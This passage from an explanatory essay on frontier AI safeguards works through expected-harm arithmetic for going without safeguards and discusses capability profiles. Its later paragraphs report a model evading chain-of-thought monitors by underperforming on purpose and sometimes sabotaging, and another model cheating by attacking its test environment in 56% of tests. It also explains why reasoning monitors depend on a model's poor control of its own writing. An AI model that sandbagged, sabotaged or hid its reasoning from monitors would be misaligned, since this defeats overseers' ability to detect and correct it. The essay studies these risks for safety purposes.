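The developer can do without safeguards only if q is above about 89%. This is hard to achieve because a component must really be missing and nobody must fill the gap while the model is in use. In the earlier example about test results, a failure under good elicitation made it 95% likely that a component was missing. If there is also a 90% chance that nobody fills a real gap, q is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The expected harm is then about 11.5, and safeguards are worth using. After a failure on an ordinary test, which made a missing component 76% likely, q would be about 68% and the expected harm about 19.

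The result also depends on the size of the harm and how much of it the safeguards prevent. If the harm were 10,000 units, even a 0.5% chance would justify spending up to 50, so the developer would need safeguards however confident it was in the gap. If the safeguards prevented only half of the original harm, the break-even chance would rise from 1% to 2%, and with q at 85.5% they would no longer be worth 10.

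A developer can introduce cheaper safeguards at a much lower chance of harm than would justify expensive ones. If the harm would cause a loss of 1,000, a monitoring system that costs 1 and prevents half of that loss is worth having at a 0.5% chance of harm, because it prevents an expected loss of 2.5. Google DeepMind's practice of adding protections before a critical level allows for this approach.

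All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to within half a percentage point. A developer who cares especially about irreversible harm might also pay more than the expected loss to prevent it. But the calculation shows that a developer whose defence rests on a missing component has to establish more than that the component is probably missing. The developer also has to show that the harm requires it, that nothing else can replace it, and that both will remain true for as long as people can use the model.

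### How a component profile can help

A profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses can still improve these estimates. If the profile shows that a model writes excellent attack programs but loses track of long operations, better memory could make it much more dangerous. Evaluators can check this by giving the model a good note-keeping system and repeating the test. If the model completes the attack, the memory gap offers little protection. If it still fails with several different note-keeping systems, the developer has better evidence that the gap will last.

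Developers can also withhold a component. The Preparedness Framework lists among its possible safeguards a design in which a model lacks the means to persist long enough to cause harm. A company could, for example, erase an agent's notes after every task. This protects people only while the company controls the harness. If the company published the weights or thieves stole them, others could add their own memory system.

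Some safeguards depend less obviously on a model's weaknesses. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of unauthorised plans, which works better if a model has trouble controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. Burnell and colleagues include control of one's own thinking in metacognition, so progress on that component could weaken this safeguard without making a model better at cyberattacks.

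But a profile of a system's capacities doesn't show what it tends to do. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely hard security tasks, along with opportunities to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is the more capable attacker. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring such tendencies separately. They also say that cognitive tests cannot replace tests of the whole system in the setting where people will use it.

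OpenAI has since given more weight to evidence about behaviour in its decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.
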